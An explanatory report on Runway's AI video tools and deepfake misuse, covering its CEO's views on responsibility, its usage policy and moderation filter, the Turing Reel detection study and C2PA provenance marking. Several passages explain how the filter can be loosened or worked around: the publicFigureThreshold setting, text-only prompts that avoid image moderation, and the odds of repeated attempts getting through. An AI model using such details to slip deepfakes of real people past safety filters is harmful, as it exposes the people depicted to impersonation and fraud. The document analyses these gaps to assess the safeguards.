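# Cristóbal Valenzuela and Runway on deepfakes, content provenance and the misuse of AI video

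## Who Valenzuela thinks is responsible for misuse

Runway is a New York company that builds AI models for generating and editing video. Cristóbal Valenzuela, who grew up in Chile, founded it in 2018 with Anastasis Germanidis and Alejandro Matamala Ortiz, his classmates at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program, which combines art and engineering. Runway has raised over $860 million, according to NYU Tisch's profile page *Cristóbal Valenzuela*. Konrad (2026), in *Runway’s Cris Valenzuela*, reports a valuation of $5.3 billion and customers that include Allstate, Siemens and many film studios.

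Most articles about Valenzuela call him Runway's chief executive, a title he has shared with Germanidis since February 26, 2026. Runway's announcement, *New Leaders to Support Our Next Phase of Growth* (2026), describes the change as formalizing an existing structure. Valenzuela was sole CEO, at least on paper, when he made nearly all the statements on misuse that follow.

Runway (2025) describes its Gen-1 model, from 2023, as the first video generation model open to the public. Gen-2 followed the same year and could produce a clip from a typed description alone. In 2025 Runway released Gen-4, an editing model called Aleph and, in December, Gen-4.5, which it still presents as its most advanced video model. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* lists no successor up to November 20, 2026, but it does list regular additions of other firms' video models, such as ByteDance's Seedance, which Runway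 now sells access to. Runway's own newer research has gone into "world models", which generate a scene frame by frame in real time while a user steers it.

### Deepfakes and the price of making one

A deepfake is synthetic or altered video, image or audio that makes a real person appear to do or say something they did not. It is one kind of synthetic media, which covers anything AI has generated or substantially altered, whether or not it is meant to deceive. Journalists often use "deepfake" more loosely, for any realistic fake.

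Filmmakers have manipulated footage for more than a century, as Metz (2023) points out in *Instant videos could represent the next leap in AI technology*, but few people had the skill to find suitable footage and alter it convincingly. Text-to-video models remove most of that work. During training, a model analyzes large numbers of captioned images and videos and learns which visual features go with which words. When a user types a new description, one neural network turns it into a list of features the picture might include, and a second, called a diffusion model, generates the pixels. For video, the model must also keep each frame consistent with the one before. Users don't need to understand this process, and Metz wrote that such systems could in time replace editing skills with the press of a button.

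In *Runway CEO Cris Valenzuela wants Hollywood to embrace AI video*, Patel describes the basic routine, in which a user uploads a reference image or makes one in Runway, types a prompt, and gets back a video sequence. If the image is a photograph of a real person and no filter stops it, the maker of a fake needs no footage of the victim. In December 2025, WBUR (2025) reported that Sora 2, OpenAI's rival product, let anyone with a smartphone create hyper-realistic deepfakes from a simple text prompt. Valenzuela told Patel he hopes the cost of any piece of content will fall to the cost of inference, meaning the computing needed to run the model once. He was talking about advertisements and films, but the same fall in cost would apply to deepfakes.

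### What Valenzuela has said since 2023

Google and Meta unveiled video generators in 2022 but kept them from the public because they worried that people would use them to spread disinformation faster. In April 2023, as Runway prepared to open its own text-to-video service to a small group of testers, Valenzuela told Metz that the technology was too important to keep in a research lab, despite its risks. "You need to have people actually using it," he said.

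The clips of that time were four seconds long and blurry up close, so the immediate danger was modest. Two years later, Valenzuela explained the reasoning more fully to Patel. Researchers spend a long time on a model, he said, and within minutes of its release somebody uses it in a way nobody planned. His example was people uploading a photo of themselves to try on clothes from online shops. This is a fair argument for learning by release, but its weakness is that a developer who cannot foresee the good uses will also miss bad ones. A tool that puts new clothes on you in your own photo will work on someone else's photo too. Google and Meta drew the opposite lesson from much the same uncertainty. Google has since released its own video generator, Veo, so it is hard to say how much longer the public would have waited had Runway held back.

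During the Hollywood strikes later in 2023, Valenzuela said critics should try the tools before judging them. "If you want to understand how it works, use it," he told VentureBeat. He told TIME the same year that all the media and entertainment people consume would eventually be AI-generated.

Valenzuela addressed blame more directly in the June 2025 interview with Patel, where he compared Runway to a camera. A person can use a camera to make a great film or get into trouble, he said, and the choice is theirs. He recalled buying bootleg films in Chile that someone had shot from a cinema seat, and said society had responded by keeping cameras legal and banning filming in cinemas. Patel had been pressing him about copyright, not deepfakes, but the same view of responsibility readily applies to both. Valenzuela also said that some uses of AI should be prevented, with "systems of regulation and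 safety on top".

That August, on Rapid Response, a podcast from Masters of Scale, Bob Safian mentioned deepfakes, scams and lawyers' worries about video evidence in court. He asked Valenzuela whether Runway was responsible for protecting against these or was just a toolmaker. Valenzuela called it a social responsibility, "not the responsibility of a company or one person" so much as of everyone together. He returned to the point near the end of the interview, adding that society can prevent misuse and will work around it. He put shared responsibility ahead of a company's but did not say that a company has none, and Runway has its own written rules and filters.

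Valenzuela's tone is sharper in The Ankler's interview from the same month, *'What's Ethical AI?'* The headline was his reply when asked about ethical AI. He warned that regulation would "stifle" innovation, and The Ankler quotes him as saying "You take the responsibility". Given the camera comparison, "you" probably means the person using the tool.

The warning about regulation seems to conflict with what Valenzuela had told Patel in June. He may accept rules on what people do with AI video but object to rules on building it, or he may have been speaking loosely on one of the two occasions.

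Neira (2026), in *¿Tiene Hollywood los actores contados?*, reports a talk in Turin on October 16 in which Valenzuela argued that AI can replace actors and that this is in some sense already happening. Neira adds that such claims need careful examination when they come from people whose business is building the tools. The same caution applies to Valenzuela's views on misuse, since Runway saves money and trouble if others are mainly responsible for preventing it. In January 2026, Runway said that developers bear some of the responsibility, which is a little more than Valenzuela conceded in August 2025.

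### The comparison with cars

Valenzuela argued to Safian that responsibility for misuse should be shared, and he compared AI video to cars. Cars are dangerous but have done a great deal for society, and people made the danger tolerable by developing norms, seat belts and driving licenses together. AI video is also a powerful technology, he said, so society as a whole should work out its safeguards rather than expect a single company to do it.

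Valenzuela's history is accurate, but it does not support his conclusion. Licenses place a duty on drivers, but US federal rules have required carmakers to install seat belts since 1968, and federal law makes them recall cars with safety defects. When society decided that cars should be safer, it did much of this by requiring manufacturers to act. Collective responsibility is therefore compatible with a company's legal duty, and people often put the first into practice through the second. Two of Valenzuela's three examples, seat belts and licenses, are also plainly regulation.

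Road safety also shows why an inquiry into misuse shouldn't stop at the user. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* examines the often-repeated statistic that human drivers cause 94 percent of accidents. The US road-safety regulator, which produced the number, had cautioned that the driver's error was only the last event in a causal chain and should not be read as the cause of the crash. Typing a prompt is likewise the last step in making a deepfake. The developer has already decided what the model can do, who gets access and which requests the service refuses.

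Valenzuela's view has some merit, since most crashes are accidents, whereas a person who fakes a video of a politician or an ex-partner usually means to do harm. That intent puts more of the blame on the user, and a determined user whom Runway turns away can try a competitor. But if one company's restraint achieves little because others will serve the same customer, the remedy is a rule that binds all of them, which is the sort of rule he told The Ankler would stifle innovation.

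Unlike a carmaker, Runway also keeps control of its product after selling it. Its models run on Google's cloud, as Valenzuela confirmed to Patel, and each clip requires a new request that Runway can inspect and decline. Runway may be more like a rental firm that hands over the keys again for each trip. We would expect such a firm to consider who is asking and where they say they are going.

### The Lumière train

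Valenzuela's other historical argument is about viewers. When Safian asked whether a world of uncertain video made him uneasy, he told the story of the Lumière brothers' film of a train pulling into a station. The first audience supposedly ran from the theater, but people stopped running after they had seen enough films, and now everybody knows that Superman can't fly. By this argument, people confuse image and reality when a medium is new, as AI video is, and stop once they have seen enough of it. Valenzuela summarized the point more modestly, saying that "exposure also matters."

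The film shows the station at La Ciotat, on the Mediterranean coast, not one in Paris as Valenzuela said, but that slip is harmless. More importantly, the stampede probably never happened. The film historian Martin Loiperdinger looked for contemporary reports of a panic and found none. Another film historian, Tom Gunning, has argued that early audiences were astonished to see a still photograph begin to move, and did not mistake it for a real train. Valenzuela hedged the tale with "the story goes", and his argument could hold without it, since people do get used to new media. But the corrected history suggests that the setting protected those spectators. They had bought tickets and sat down in front of a screen, so they knew they were watching a show even though they had no practice at watching films.

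Superman is also an odd example because viewers can dismiss a flying man, knowing that people cannot fly. A good deepfake shows something ordinary, like an executive asking for a payment, so viewers cannot tell it is fake from general knowledge alone.

The evidence on detection also does not support Valenzuela's claim that exposure teaches people to recognize AI video. Drew reports in *AI Videos Nearly Indistinguishable From Real Videos, Runway Finds* that Runway asked more than 1,000 people to tell real videos from similar ones made with Gen-4.5. They were right 57.1 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing. By then, the public had lived with AI video for more than two years. The test did not check the claim directly by comparing heavy viewers with novices, but any learning has evidently not kept pace with the models. Phillip Isola of MIT, who had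 spent years building image generators, still fell for the fake pictures of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat in 2023, which a Chicago construction worker had made with Midjourney.

Exposure may instead teach people a general distrust. Isola told Metz that nobody can take images on the internet at face value anymore. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), the digital forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of the content people widely view online is fake. Distrust protects against fakes, but it also spreads to genuine footage, including the courtroom evidence Safian had asked about. Valenzuela did not address that problem.

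Like Valenzuela, Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025) look to history for guidance. In *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, they use earlier audiovisual technologies to consider how deepfakes will affect society. The paper by Wilde that prompted their discussion has the phrase "institutional backstop" in its title, which suggests a less comfortable reading of the past, in which courts, newsrooms and similar institutions did much of the adjusting.

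### Fiction and deception

Valenzuela's best argument is that a synthetic video is objectionable only if someone is using it to deceive the viewer. He asked Safian whether their conversation would be less interesting if he turned out to be AI-generated. A student who learns physics from an AI tutor has still learned physics, and cinema audiences enjoy what they know is unreal. But he said that a fake person pretending to be real on a Zoom call would be "strange", and that "there should be some disclosure of sorts", which he then described as a social norm.

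The distinction is right, and any sensible rule about synthetic media needs it. Safian objected that although he knows a film is fiction because it is a film, a clip could reach him some other way, with nothing around it to mark it as entertainment. Valenzuela answered that this depends on the format and the medium, which more or less grants the objection, because a social media feed mostly lacks the context that a theater provides.

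Vargas (2026), in *AI’s latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement*, reports that AI-generated and recycled disaster footage from Venezuela and China spread online in July 2026 faster than reliable information, leaving users to sort eyewitness video from engagement bait by themselves. Many clips of this kind would fall outside the strict definition of a deepfake because they need not show an identifiable person, but they deceive people just as well. A clip can also become misleading when someone posts an effects shot as fiction and a stranger reposts it as news.

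A social norm works on people who care what others think of them, so it will probably get a studio or an advertiser to disclose that a video is AI-generated. A fraudster on a video call has no reason to comply, because disclosure would ruin the fraud, and the money will be gone before anyone disapproves.

Runway's own research has made Valenzuela's hypothetical call much easier to stage. In December 2025, Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) announced a model for conversational avatars. According to Runway's *Research Papers*, Runway Characters followed in July 2026. It turns a single image, including one of a photorealistic human, into a talking figure that answers in real time. It produces 24 high-definition frames a second and spends about 37 milliseconds on each, slightly less than the roughly 42 milliseconds each frame is on screen, so the face keeps up with live speech. Obvious uses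 include tutors like the one Valenzuela imagined and the caller who, in his view, ought to disclose.

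## What Runway forbids and how its filters enforce it

Runway's usage policy, which the company last updated on March 6, lists what users may not make with its tools (Runway, 2026).

Four of the rules apply directly to deepfakes. Users may not impersonate a person or an organization, and they may not use the service to "defraud, scam, or deliberately mislead others". They need permission to use another person's image, video or audio, and they may not try to make or modify nude or sexual images of someone who did not agree to them. Runway has no separate rule for elections, so fake videos of candidates fall under the same rules as fake videos of anyone else.

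The word "audio" is a recent addition. The previous version, from August 2025, required permission only for images and video (Runway, 2025). The change makes sense given what the tools can do. According to the reference guide for Runway's API, which lets other companies' software call its models directly, developers can now clone a voice from a recording of one to 30 seconds.

The March version has extra rules for Characters, Runway's talking avatars. Users may not base a character on the face or voice of anyone under 18, design one for children, or have one give medical, legal or financial advice or imitate a therapist. Most of these rules protect the person talking to the character. Only the general rule on permission protects an adult whose photograph is made into a character. To create a character through the API, a developer must supply a name, an image, a personality and a voice, but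 does not have to show that the person in the image agreed.

The usage policy also does not require a character to disclose that it is synthetic, though Valenzuela thinks a fake caller should. The closest requirement is in Runway's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), under which apps built on the API must prominently display "Powered by Runway". That label would help someone chatting to a character inside such an app, but someone on a video call would not see it if the caller pipes in only the character's face and voice.

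Software can enforce some of these rules much better than others. Because Runway bans all adult nudity, its filter can block most intimate deepfakes by detecting nudity, without working out whether anyone consented. A filter can't tell from an image whether the person in it gave permission, since a holiday photo of a woman looks the same whether she or her ex-partner uploaded it. Impersonation is even harder to detect because it often depends on what the user tells people about the clip after downloading it. For rules on permission and impersonation, a filter can only check rough proxies, such as whether the face belongs to somebody famous.

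### One request, from prompt to refusal

Runway takes some precautions before a user can upload a photograph of a man and ask for a video of him doing what the user describes. According to Runway's *Building new worlds responsibly*, the company filters its training data, trains its models further to avoid some kinds of harmful content, and runs its own attacks on them before launch to find weaknesses.

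The request then goes through the moderation filter, a set of automated classifiers. The filter checks every part of the request, so it blocks a forbidden photograph even if the prompt is harmless. If the inputs pass, the model generates the video. The filter then scans the result, because harmless-looking inputs can still produce a video that breaks the rules, either by accident or because the user worded the prompt to evade the filter.

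If the filter refuses a request made through the API, the developer's software receives the status "FAILED" and a code. Runway's *Task Failures* explains that a code beginning SAFETY.INPUT means the filter rejected something the user submitted, while SAFETY.OUTPUT means it rejected the finished video. The rest of the code indicates the likely cause, as in SAFETY.INPUT.IMAGE, but Runway warns that this part is only a best effort, so a developer may receive the code for a forbidden prompt on a request that had no prompt. A fault in the moderation process has its own code and also makes the request fail, which is safer than letting it through unchecked.

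When a filter blocks a request on Runway's website, the user sees a message naming the input at fault and the kind of content detected. Anyone who thinks the filter is wrong can click "Send feedback", but must change the input before trying again. Support staff cannot override a block, according to Runway's *Why am I receiving errors when trying to generate?* The feedback goes to Runway's researchers, who use it to reduce later mistakes.

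Runway automatically suspends users who trigger the filter repeatedly. It has not published how many refusals this takes, perhaps because abusers who knew the limit could stay just under it. A suspended user can appeal by email, and a human reviews the appeal. According to Runway's *Account Suspensions for Usage Violations*, if the appeal fails, the company cancels the plan without a refund and the user loses access to the account and everything stored in it. A small studio could lose access to a project it was still working on.

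Blocked requests have also become more expensive for developers. In May 2025, Runway promised in *Content Moderation* to refund the credits for blocked requests, but warned that this could change. In the 2026 version, *Content Moderation System*, a blocked request costs as much as a successful one. A sample response in the API reference still shows a blocked image costing nothing, so either the sample is out of date or there are exceptions. Charging makes it expensive to probe the filter for gaps and gives developers a reason to screen their users' prompts first, as Runway advises. But developers also pay when the filter blocks a request by mistake, which leaves Runway with less of a financial reason to fix its errors.

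### How often the filter is right

Runway's most recent published accuracy figures are from October 2024, before Gen-4, Aleph and Gen-4.5, so they may not describe the filter in use today. *Foundations for Safe Generative Media* (Ghadiyaram, 2024) compared Runway's in-house image and video moderation system with the best outside tool the company had tested, using data neither system had seen before.

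| | Runway's filter | Best outside tool |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 83% | 70% |
| Recall | 88% | 79% |
| False-positive rate | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Precision (calculated) | 79% | 63% |

Recall is the share of violating items that a filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted items that it wrongly blocks. Precision is the share of blocked items that did violate the rules. Ghadiyaram did not give the filter's precision, but we can calculate it from the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R). The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1). Runway's filter has an F1 score of 0.83 and a recall of 0.88, which gives a precision of about 79 percent.

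If a fraction *v* of the test items broke the rules, the filter correctly blocked 0.88*v* of all test items and wrongly blocked 0.028(1 − *v*). Since 79 percent of the blocks were correct, *v* must be about 10 percent. The outside tool's figures imply about 11 percent, so the published numbers are at least consistent with each other.

Runway's real traffic may well contain a smaller share of bad requests than that. Most customers presumably want an advertisement or a film shot, and the company has not published how many requests break its rules. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 requests do. At the same error rates, the filter would catch 880 of the 1,000 bad requests and miss 120. It would also wrongly block 2.8 percent of the 99,000 good ones, or about 2,770. Only about a quarter of its blocks would be correct, because good requests far outnumber bad ones.

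| Share of 100,000 requests that break the rules | Caught | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,800 | 1,200 | 2,520 | 78% |
| 1% | 880 | 120 | 2,772 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 12 | 2,797 | 3% |

This makes automatic suspension riskier than it appears from the headline figures. An honest customer who makes 100 clips would have about three wrongly blocked on average, but the errors are unlikely to fall evenly. Someone animating landscapes might never have a clip blocked, while a swimwear advertiser could easily look like a repeat offender, because Runway also limits some content featuring underwear or lingerie and the advertiser's regular work is close to that.

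Suspension is still useful because it limits how many times a person can try, and a filter that misses 12 percent of violations is weak against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of getting through, five attempts would give a 47 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. A user who resubmits the same photograph will probably be refused again, while one who learns from each refusal may have better odds than that.

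We can learn very little about deepfakes from these figures, because Ghadiyaram did not publish the test data or break the results down by category. A recall of 88 percent could be an average of excellent results on gore and poor results on something else. Ghadiyaram describes work on safeguards against depicting "known personalities" but gives no separate figure for real people's likenesses, so we don't know how often the 2024 filter stopped a fake of a celebrity, let alone of a private person.

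### The public-figure setting

According to Runway's *Why is my input getting content moderated?*, its support team cannot disable moderation for an account, a project or a topic, whatever the customer intends to make. But developers can loosen one part of the filter themselves by changing publicFigureThreshold from "auto", the default, to "low" in a request to Gen-4.5 or Aleph 2. The filter then becomes, in the words of Runway's API reference, "less strict about preventing generations that include recognizable public figures".

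There is strictly no contradiction, since the setting relaxes only one check and leaves the rest of the filter on. But in practice, a developer can relax that check by adding a line of code, without explanation, while a documentary maker who writes to support with a good reason will be turned down.

There are good reasons to offer the setting. Aleph edits existing footage, and a film studio's footage is full of famous actors. A filter that blocked every recognizable actor would stop the studio from changing the sky behind its own star. A singer may have licensed her likeness for an advertisement, or a politician may want to appear in their own campaign video. The setting should also help people who merely look like someone famous.

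Runway's rule on permission has no exception for comedy or journalism, even though people generally accept that a comedian may mock a president without asking first. A satirist could get a clip past the relaxed filter and still be breaking the usage policy, which applies whatever the filter setting.

The developer therefore has to take over the checks the filter no longer does, finding out whether the person agreed and whether viewers are likely to take the result as real. Runway's *Enterprise Terms* make business customers responsible for obtaining publicity clearances, in which people consent to the use of their likeness. Under the ordinary terms, developers must bind their own users to rules that protect Runway at least as well as its own do, and must cut off anyone they learn is breaking them. These provisions don't require developers to show Runway a clearance before choosing "low",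 and Runway has not published how much less strict the filter then becomes.

Runware, a separate company despite the similar name, also offers Runway's models through its own platform and lets its customers change the same setting, so Runway may know very little about the person who chose "low". A safer design would let a customer register one person's consent and relax the filter only for that person's face. This would mean more work for everyone, but it would match the rule on permission much better than a setting that covers every celebrity.

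### Other companies' models

Outside providers do some of the filtering for the third-party models Runway sells access to. In its guide to ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, Runway attributes most failed generations to third-party content policies and says the model's provider manages this moderation. That provider may not be ByteDance. According to Runway's *Enterprise FAQ* (2026), its providers for Seedance and Kling, another Chinese model, have promised not to process customers' data in China, which would fit an arrangement with a cloud company outside China.

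Runway's own filter probably applies as well, since the company says it scans all inputs and outputs. Runway has not explained how the two filters divide the work. It warns that resubmitting inputs that Seedance has refused can lead to automatic suspension from Runway. A customer could therefore be suspended for breaking another company's rules, and might not learn which rule, because Runway receives only limited diagnostic information from outside providers.

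The split has some safety advantages. Two filters may catch what one would miss. The API entries for Google's Veo 3.1 and for Seedance 2.5 lack the public-figure setting, so developers cannot use it to relax the checks on those models. Business customers can also switch off individual third-party models. But Ghadiyaram's figures do not cover the providers' filters, and Runway cannot retrain another company's classifier.

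Runway's Seedance 2.0 guide recommends working from text alone when a video involves realistic people, because this tends to avoid the moderation that uploaded images can trigger. The advice is probably meant for people with harmless projects, although it can read like a way around the filter. It offers little help to anyone trying to fake a private individual, because the model is unlikely to reproduce that person's face from a written description.

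Uploads are the greater risk, and another host, Adobe, has a stricter rule for them. Adobe offers Seedance 2.0 in its Firefly service, and according to its *Generate videos with Seedance*, customers may not upload reference images or videos that contain real human faces. Like Runway's ban on nudity, this rule applies whether or not the person shown has consented. It also prevents people from using their own faces, so the same rule at Runway would rule out much of what its customers in film and advertising want to do.

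The newer Seedance 2.5 accepts more source material. Runway's *Creating with Seedance 2.5* describes clips of up to 30 seconds, made from as many as 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio recordings at once. Those files could show a product, a set and a cast of invented characters, or they could be everything a person has posted on social media in a year. The guide does not explain who moderates the model.

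### When a clip gets through

Runway's terms of use make customers "entirely responsible" for what they upload and generate, and require them to cover Runway's losses if someone brings a claim over it. Runway also states that it has no obligation to screen content in advance. This is close to what Valenzuela told The Ankler. Such clauses are common among online services and do not mean that Runway's filters are a sham, but Runway provides those filters by choice. Its terms do not promise customers, or the people who appear in their videos, any particular standard of screening.

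Runway's *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content* describes a button for users to report harmful clips on the platform and a form for everyone else to report clips they find elsewhere. Staff review the reports and give priority to those about child safety. For a private person in a fully clothed deepfake, reporting may be the main protection, since the filter cannot detect that they object. But reporting happens only after the clip is made, and while Runway can delete its own copy and suspend the account, it cannot recall a file that someone has already downloaded and posted. The victim must also suspect that the clip came from Runway, and a realistic video gives no sign of this unless its provenance data has survived.

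## How Runway marks its videos, and what the marks can prove

Marks would matter less if people could recognize AI video by eye. Anastasis Germanidis, then Runway's chief technology officer, told The Information that the company decided to test this when its own employees began having trouble telling Gen-4.5's output from real footage. Runway's *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026, gives the full results behind the 57.1 percent figure.

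### What the Turing Reel measured

Runway recruited 1,043 people and showed each 20 five-second clips in random order. Ten were real stock footage, and Gen-4.5 had generated the other ten, each from the first frame of a real video. Participants could watch a clip for up to ten seconds before deciding whether it was real. They correctly identified 58.0 percent of the real clips and 56.1 percent of the generated ones.

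Runway counted people as able to tell real video from AI if they got at least 15 of the 20 right. Ninety-nine people, or 9.5 percent, did, so Runway announced that less than 10 percent could tell the difference. The numbers don't support what this seems to imply, that a skilled tenth of the population can spot the fakes and everyone else can't.

If a person has the same chance *p* of judging each clip correctly, the probability of getting at least 15 of 20 right is the sum of C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*) for *k* from 15 to 20, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* clips out of 20.

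| True accuracy per clip | Chance of scoring 15 or more | Expected number out of 1,043 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2.1% | 22 |
| 57.1% | 8.0% | 83 |
| 65% | 24.5% | 256 |
| 70% | 41.6% | 434 |

If everyone had guessed, about 22 people would have passed. If everyone had been 57.1 percent accurate, about 83 would have passed, not far below the actual 99. People probably differ a little in skill, but the result looks much more like a weak ability that most people share than a strong one that few have. The bar is also high for such a short test, so someone whose true accuracy is 65 percent would fail about three times in four.

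Runway infers from the similar scores on real and generated clips that participants had "no systematic detection strategy". That doesn't follow, because people with a weak but unbiased strategy would also score similarly on both. The similar scores show that participants were not much more inclined to answer "real" than "AI".

The results for videos of people are more relevant to deepfakes than the average. Participants were most accurate on faces, hands and human actions, at 58 to 65 percent, and least accurate on animals and architecture, at 45 to 47 percent, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. So people are somewhat better at judging the kind of video that deepfakes involve, though they still get at least a third of it wrong.

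The test could overstate or understate how hard generated videos are to spot. It used stock footage of strangers, so nobody could notice that a relative's smile or a president's walk was wrong, and five seconds gives a model little time to make mistakes. But Runway used the first result Gen-4.5 produced for each clip, whereas a forger can generate twenty and post the best. Runway was also testing its own product in the week it added image animation to Gen-4.5, and a finding that people can't tell its videos from real ones is good advertising.

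Runway concluded that detection is "an inadequate strategy for trust and verification". If viewers can't tell by looking whether a clip is real, they need to know where it came from, and the company that made it is best placed to tell them.

### How a clip gets its record

Runway uses the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies formed in 2021. Under this standard, a file carries a signed record of its origin and edits, called Content Credentials. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how this works for AI-generated media.

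Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a man and has a model turn it into a video. The generator's software then writes a series of statements, which C2PA calls assertions. They give the time of creation, the name of the software and a code for the type of source. One code means that an AI model created the whole file, and another means that AI altered existing media, which would suit footage edited with Aleph. Developers can also record the prompt, the reference images and the part of the frame that AI changed. A record of the reference image could help the man prove which photograph the forger used.

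The software then computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's data. If anyone changes the video, its hash will no longer match the original. The software combines the hash and the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, which only the signer holds. The finished package, called a manifest, is usually stored inside the video file.

Anyone can open the file in a C2PA viewer, which computes the hash again and checks the signature. The viewer must also check whether the signer is trusted, since a forger can sign files too. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains that certificate authorities vouch for signers, and that C2PA keeps lists of the authorities it trusts. If every check passes, the results show who made the statements about this exact file and that nobody has altered the file or the statements since.

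### What happens when the clip travels

The signature makes tampering evident but does not prevent anyone from removing the manifest, and people often remove it without trying to.

| What someone does with the clip | What a C2PA viewer then finds |
|---|---|
| Downloads the original file and renames it | A valid record |
| Edits it in software that supports C2PA | A new record that includes the edit and refers to the earlier version |
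| Edits it in other software that leaves the manifest in place | A record that fails validation |
| Uploads it to a platform that re-encodes it without preserving the manifest | No record |
| Plays it and records the screen | No record from the original clip |

*Verify Content Credentials*, from the dubbing company Deepdub, describes two of these cases. Deepdub's checker still works on a file that someone has moved or renamed, but it finds no manifest in one that someone has re-encoded, or compressed again. Social platforms routinely re-encode videos to save space and bandwidth. The record is therefore most likely to disappear just as the clip reaches a large audience, and the person who posts it needs no technical skill to remove the record. A platform could read the manifest before re-encoding the video and label the post, though platforms may not do this.

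A missing record proves almost nothing, because the file could be a Runway clip that has lost its manifest, the work of another company's model, or an ordinary phone recording. In *Content Credentials* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts warn that people may leave the data out for legitimate reasons, such as privacy, and that wide adoption of these records could lead the public to suspect anything without one. That suspicion would be unfair to a witness who removes the metadata from a video of police violence to avoid being identified.

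Google Cloud's *Content Credentials* notes that C2PA does not guarantee that the assertions in a file's credentials are true, and that even an AI-generated image counts as "authentic" if its credentials are valid. "Authentic" here describes the history of the file, not the events in the picture.

Valid records could even help someone discredit real footage. In September 2026, Runway added a tool that changes the frame rate of any video, whether or not Runway made it. If Runway attaches a record to the result, as it says it does to all its outputs, a genuine recording could come out of the tool with Runway's name in its history. A politician's aide could then cite the record as evidence that an embarrassing video was AI-generated. The record would be accurate, but many viewers would see Runway's name and not read the rest. The NSA and its partners discuss this general danger as the "liar's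 dividend", the benefit liars get when people no longer know what to trust.

### How to recover a lost record

There are two ways to reconnect a clip with a record it has lost. The first is a watermark, which can carry an identification number that leads to a copy of the record in an online database. The watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, so it may still be readable after re-encoding has removed the record from the file.

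The second is a fingerprint, which software computes from how the video looks or sounds. Unlike a hash, which changes completely after the slightest edit, a fingerprint is meant to stay nearly the same, so a database can match a compressed copy to its original. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file that a forger could remove. But somebody has to store a fingerprint for every clip, and near-identical clips may be hard to tell apart. The NSA paper calls credentials with both kinds of backup "Durable Content Credentials".

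Google already watermarks AI video. Google DeepMind says its SynthID system marks every frame, and that it designed the signal to survive cropping, filters, frame rate changes and compression. People can upload a video to Google's Gemini app to check for the signal, and the app can identify which seconds of the sound or picture contain it. The check only detects Google's own watermark, so a clip that tests negative could still have come from Runway, or from a model that adds no watermark.

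### What Runway has promised and delivered

Runway first committed to marking its videos in June 2024, with its Gen-3 Alpha model. SiliconANGLE's *Runway debuts new Gen-3 Alpha model for generating videos* (2024) reported that the company would add a C2PA-based system to identify the model's videos as AI-generated.

That October, Ghadiyaram wrote that Runway had adopted C2PA by "adding invisible watermarks to every Runway generation, thereby retaining evidence in the metadata". This description mixes two techniques. A watermark is part of the picture, while metadata is stored beside it in the file. Runway may have used both, or Ghadiyaram may have used "watermark" loosely to mean the C2PA manifest. The difference matters a lot for the man in the fake video, because only a real watermark would be likely to survive on social media.

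Runway's statements in January 2026 make the loose reading more likely. The company wrote in The Turing Reel that all its outputs include C2PA metadata, but that the standard "is not infallible" and the world needs more capable ones. It did not mention a watermark, though that would have been the obvious place to do so. TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality* reported that Runway was still working on ways to watermark its output reliably. If every clip had carried an invisible watermark since 2024, Runway evidently did not consider it good enough.

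Little seems to have changed since. In August 2026, Runway's safety page listed C2PA as its only provenance signal, and Runway announced neither a watermark nor a public checker in its product updates from mid-September to November 20. So metadata is the only invisible mark we can be fairly confident Runway uses today.

According to ClipJury (2026), a site that reviews the commercial terms of video tools, Runway also puts its own visible mark on every video that free users export and removes it for subscribers, whose plans start at $12 a month with annual billing. The mark works better as an incentive to subscribe than as a safeguard, because a fraudster can easily afford a subscription.

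It is unclear whether Runway has its own page for checking videos. FAXTR's *How to Tell If a Video Was Made With Runway*, a guide from a fact-checking site, mentions a Runway Verify page for Content Credentials, but Runway's safety page doesn't link to one. This hardly matters for an intact file, since anyone can read its manifest on the public Content Credentials website. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* describes a similar check in Gemini for people who sign in. For a clip that has lost its manifest, FAXTR says no public tool can read a Runway watermark, though it also repeats the claim that every generation has a watermark.

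### Clips from other companies' models

Runway's statement about "Runway-generated" outputs may not cover clips from the outside models the company sells access to. Runway's FAQ for business customers covers data protection, training and legal liability for these models, but not whether their clips carry provenance data.

Other hosts have been more explicit. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* says that Adobe attaches C2PA metadata to AI content in its enterprise marketing applications, including content from the third-party models those applications support. fal hosts many companies' models, and its *Verify* says that the company signs everything people generate through its hosted applications, adds an invisible watermark, and lets anyone check a file without an account.

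Google builds SynthID into its Veo video model, so a Veo clip made through Runway probably carries it. If so, a customer who wants a clip to remain identifiable after it has been on social media may do better with Google's model than with Runway's own.

### What the law now requires

Runway could mostly choose whether to mark its videos until August 2, 2026, when California's AI Transparency Act took effect. The law applies to companies that create a generative AI system with more than one million monthly visitors or users and make it publicly accessible in the state, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

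Runway almost certainly qualifies. Runway's *Building Real-World Intelligence* advertises more than 60 million users. That figure probably includes everyone who has ever signed up, but Runway would cross the threshold if slightly more than one in sixty of them came back in a given month. The law's exemption for films and games that contain no user-generated content does not cover Runway's service.

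Companies under the law have three main duties:

- They must put a hidden disclosure in every AI-generated image, video and audio file. It must identify the content, the system and its version, and the date, and it must be durable and follow widely accepted industry standards.
- They must give users the option of a clear visible label that is very hard to remove, as far as this is technically feasible.
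- They must provide a free public detection tool that accepts uploads and web links and that other software can use.

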